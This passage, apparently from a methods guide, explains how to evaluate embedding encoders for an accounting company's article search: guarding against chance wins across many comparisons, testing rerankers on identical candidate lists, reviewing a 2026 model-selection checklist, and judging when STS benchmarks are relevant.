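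Testing more encoders makes it more likely that one will appear better by chance. Four encoders make six pairs, and if all four were equally good, six independent comparisons at the 5% level would have about a 26% chance of showing at least one "significant" difference. One safeguard is to hold back some queries and use them only to compare the final two candidates.

After this, the company can show the old search to some customers and the new one to others, and compare how often each group finds what it needs. *Do Static Embeddings Add Value to Hybrid Dutch Retrieval?* notes that such online tests measure the practical effect directly but require a working system and enough users.

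### Testing a reranker

If the company keeps BM25 and uses an encoder only to reorder its results, every encoder should receive the same list of candidates. Otherwise an encoder could score higher just because its list was better.

The company should also report how often the first stage found no relevant article. Suppose that BM25's top 100 results include a relevant article for 255 of the 300 queries, or 85%. No reranker can then have an MRR above 0.85 over all the queries. An encoder that scores 0.68 over all 300 queries scores 0.80 over those 255. Reporting only the 0.80 would make the search look better than it is and hide that improving the first stage might help customers more than a better reranker.

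### Can a checklist replace the test?

Baidya's 2026 guide offers a decision framework for choosing an embedding model without an in-house test. It asks four questions:

1. What is the main task? Baidya recommends models such as E5, GTR and BGE for retrieval, and ST5 or SimCSE for semantic similarity.
2. How much delay is acceptable? In Baidya's tests, a typical query took about 31 milliseconds with the E5 models and 232 with T3EM, a commercial model that runs on its provider's servers.
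3. How long are the documents? Long ones need a model with a high input limit.
4. How similar is the wording of queries and documents? If it differs a lot, the guide recommends a model trained for asymmetric search.

For the accounting company, the first and last answers both point to encoders trained for search. Baidya's measurements on four English datasets support this. The two models trained to match sentences, LaBSE and a multilingual MPNet, averaged nDCG@10 scores of 0.188 and 0.243, while multilingual E5-large averaged 0.546 and T3EM 0.638.

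The guide's advice on specific models is weaker. It makes multilingual E5-large the default when the requirements are unknown, ahead of the English E5-large, which scored 0.538. That lead depends on TREC-COVID, which has only 50 queries. On the other three datasets, the English model leads by 0.502 to 0.494. The guide also recommends ST5 for semantic similarity but doesn't list it as the best model on any STS dataset. Most of the models are several years old, and the scores for newer ones such as Qwen3-Embedding are estimates based on public results.

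The four questions are a sensible way to rule out unsuitable models, but they can't show which of the suitable ones will work best on the company's articles.

### When does STS belong in the suite?

STS is a reasonable test for checking paraphrases or merging duplicate records, because both tasks look for texts with the same meaning, but the developer should add pairs from the intended domain. If the accounting company wants to merge duplicate tickets, it should label pairs of its own tickets, choose a similarity threshold on some of them and measure F1 on the rest. The test pairs should include duplicates at a realistic rate, because precision falls when matches are rare.

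STS is also useful for quick checks during training, when the models being compared use similar methods. A sudden fall in the score may reveal a mistake, such as a wrong instruction or the wrong way of combining token vectors. A rise is weaker evidence, because training on NLI pairs can improve STS much more than search. For a search encoder, a small retrieval test such as *HAKARI-Bench* is more relevant.

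Evaluators should ignore STS scores when making the final choice between strong encoders for asymmetric search. For the same reason, they should not choose by an overall leaderboard score, where a lead on STS can hide weaker retrieval.

If the accounting company wants to use one stored vector per text for both article search and ticket merging, it should run both tests on those vectors and decide in advance how much search quality it would give up for better duplicate detection.
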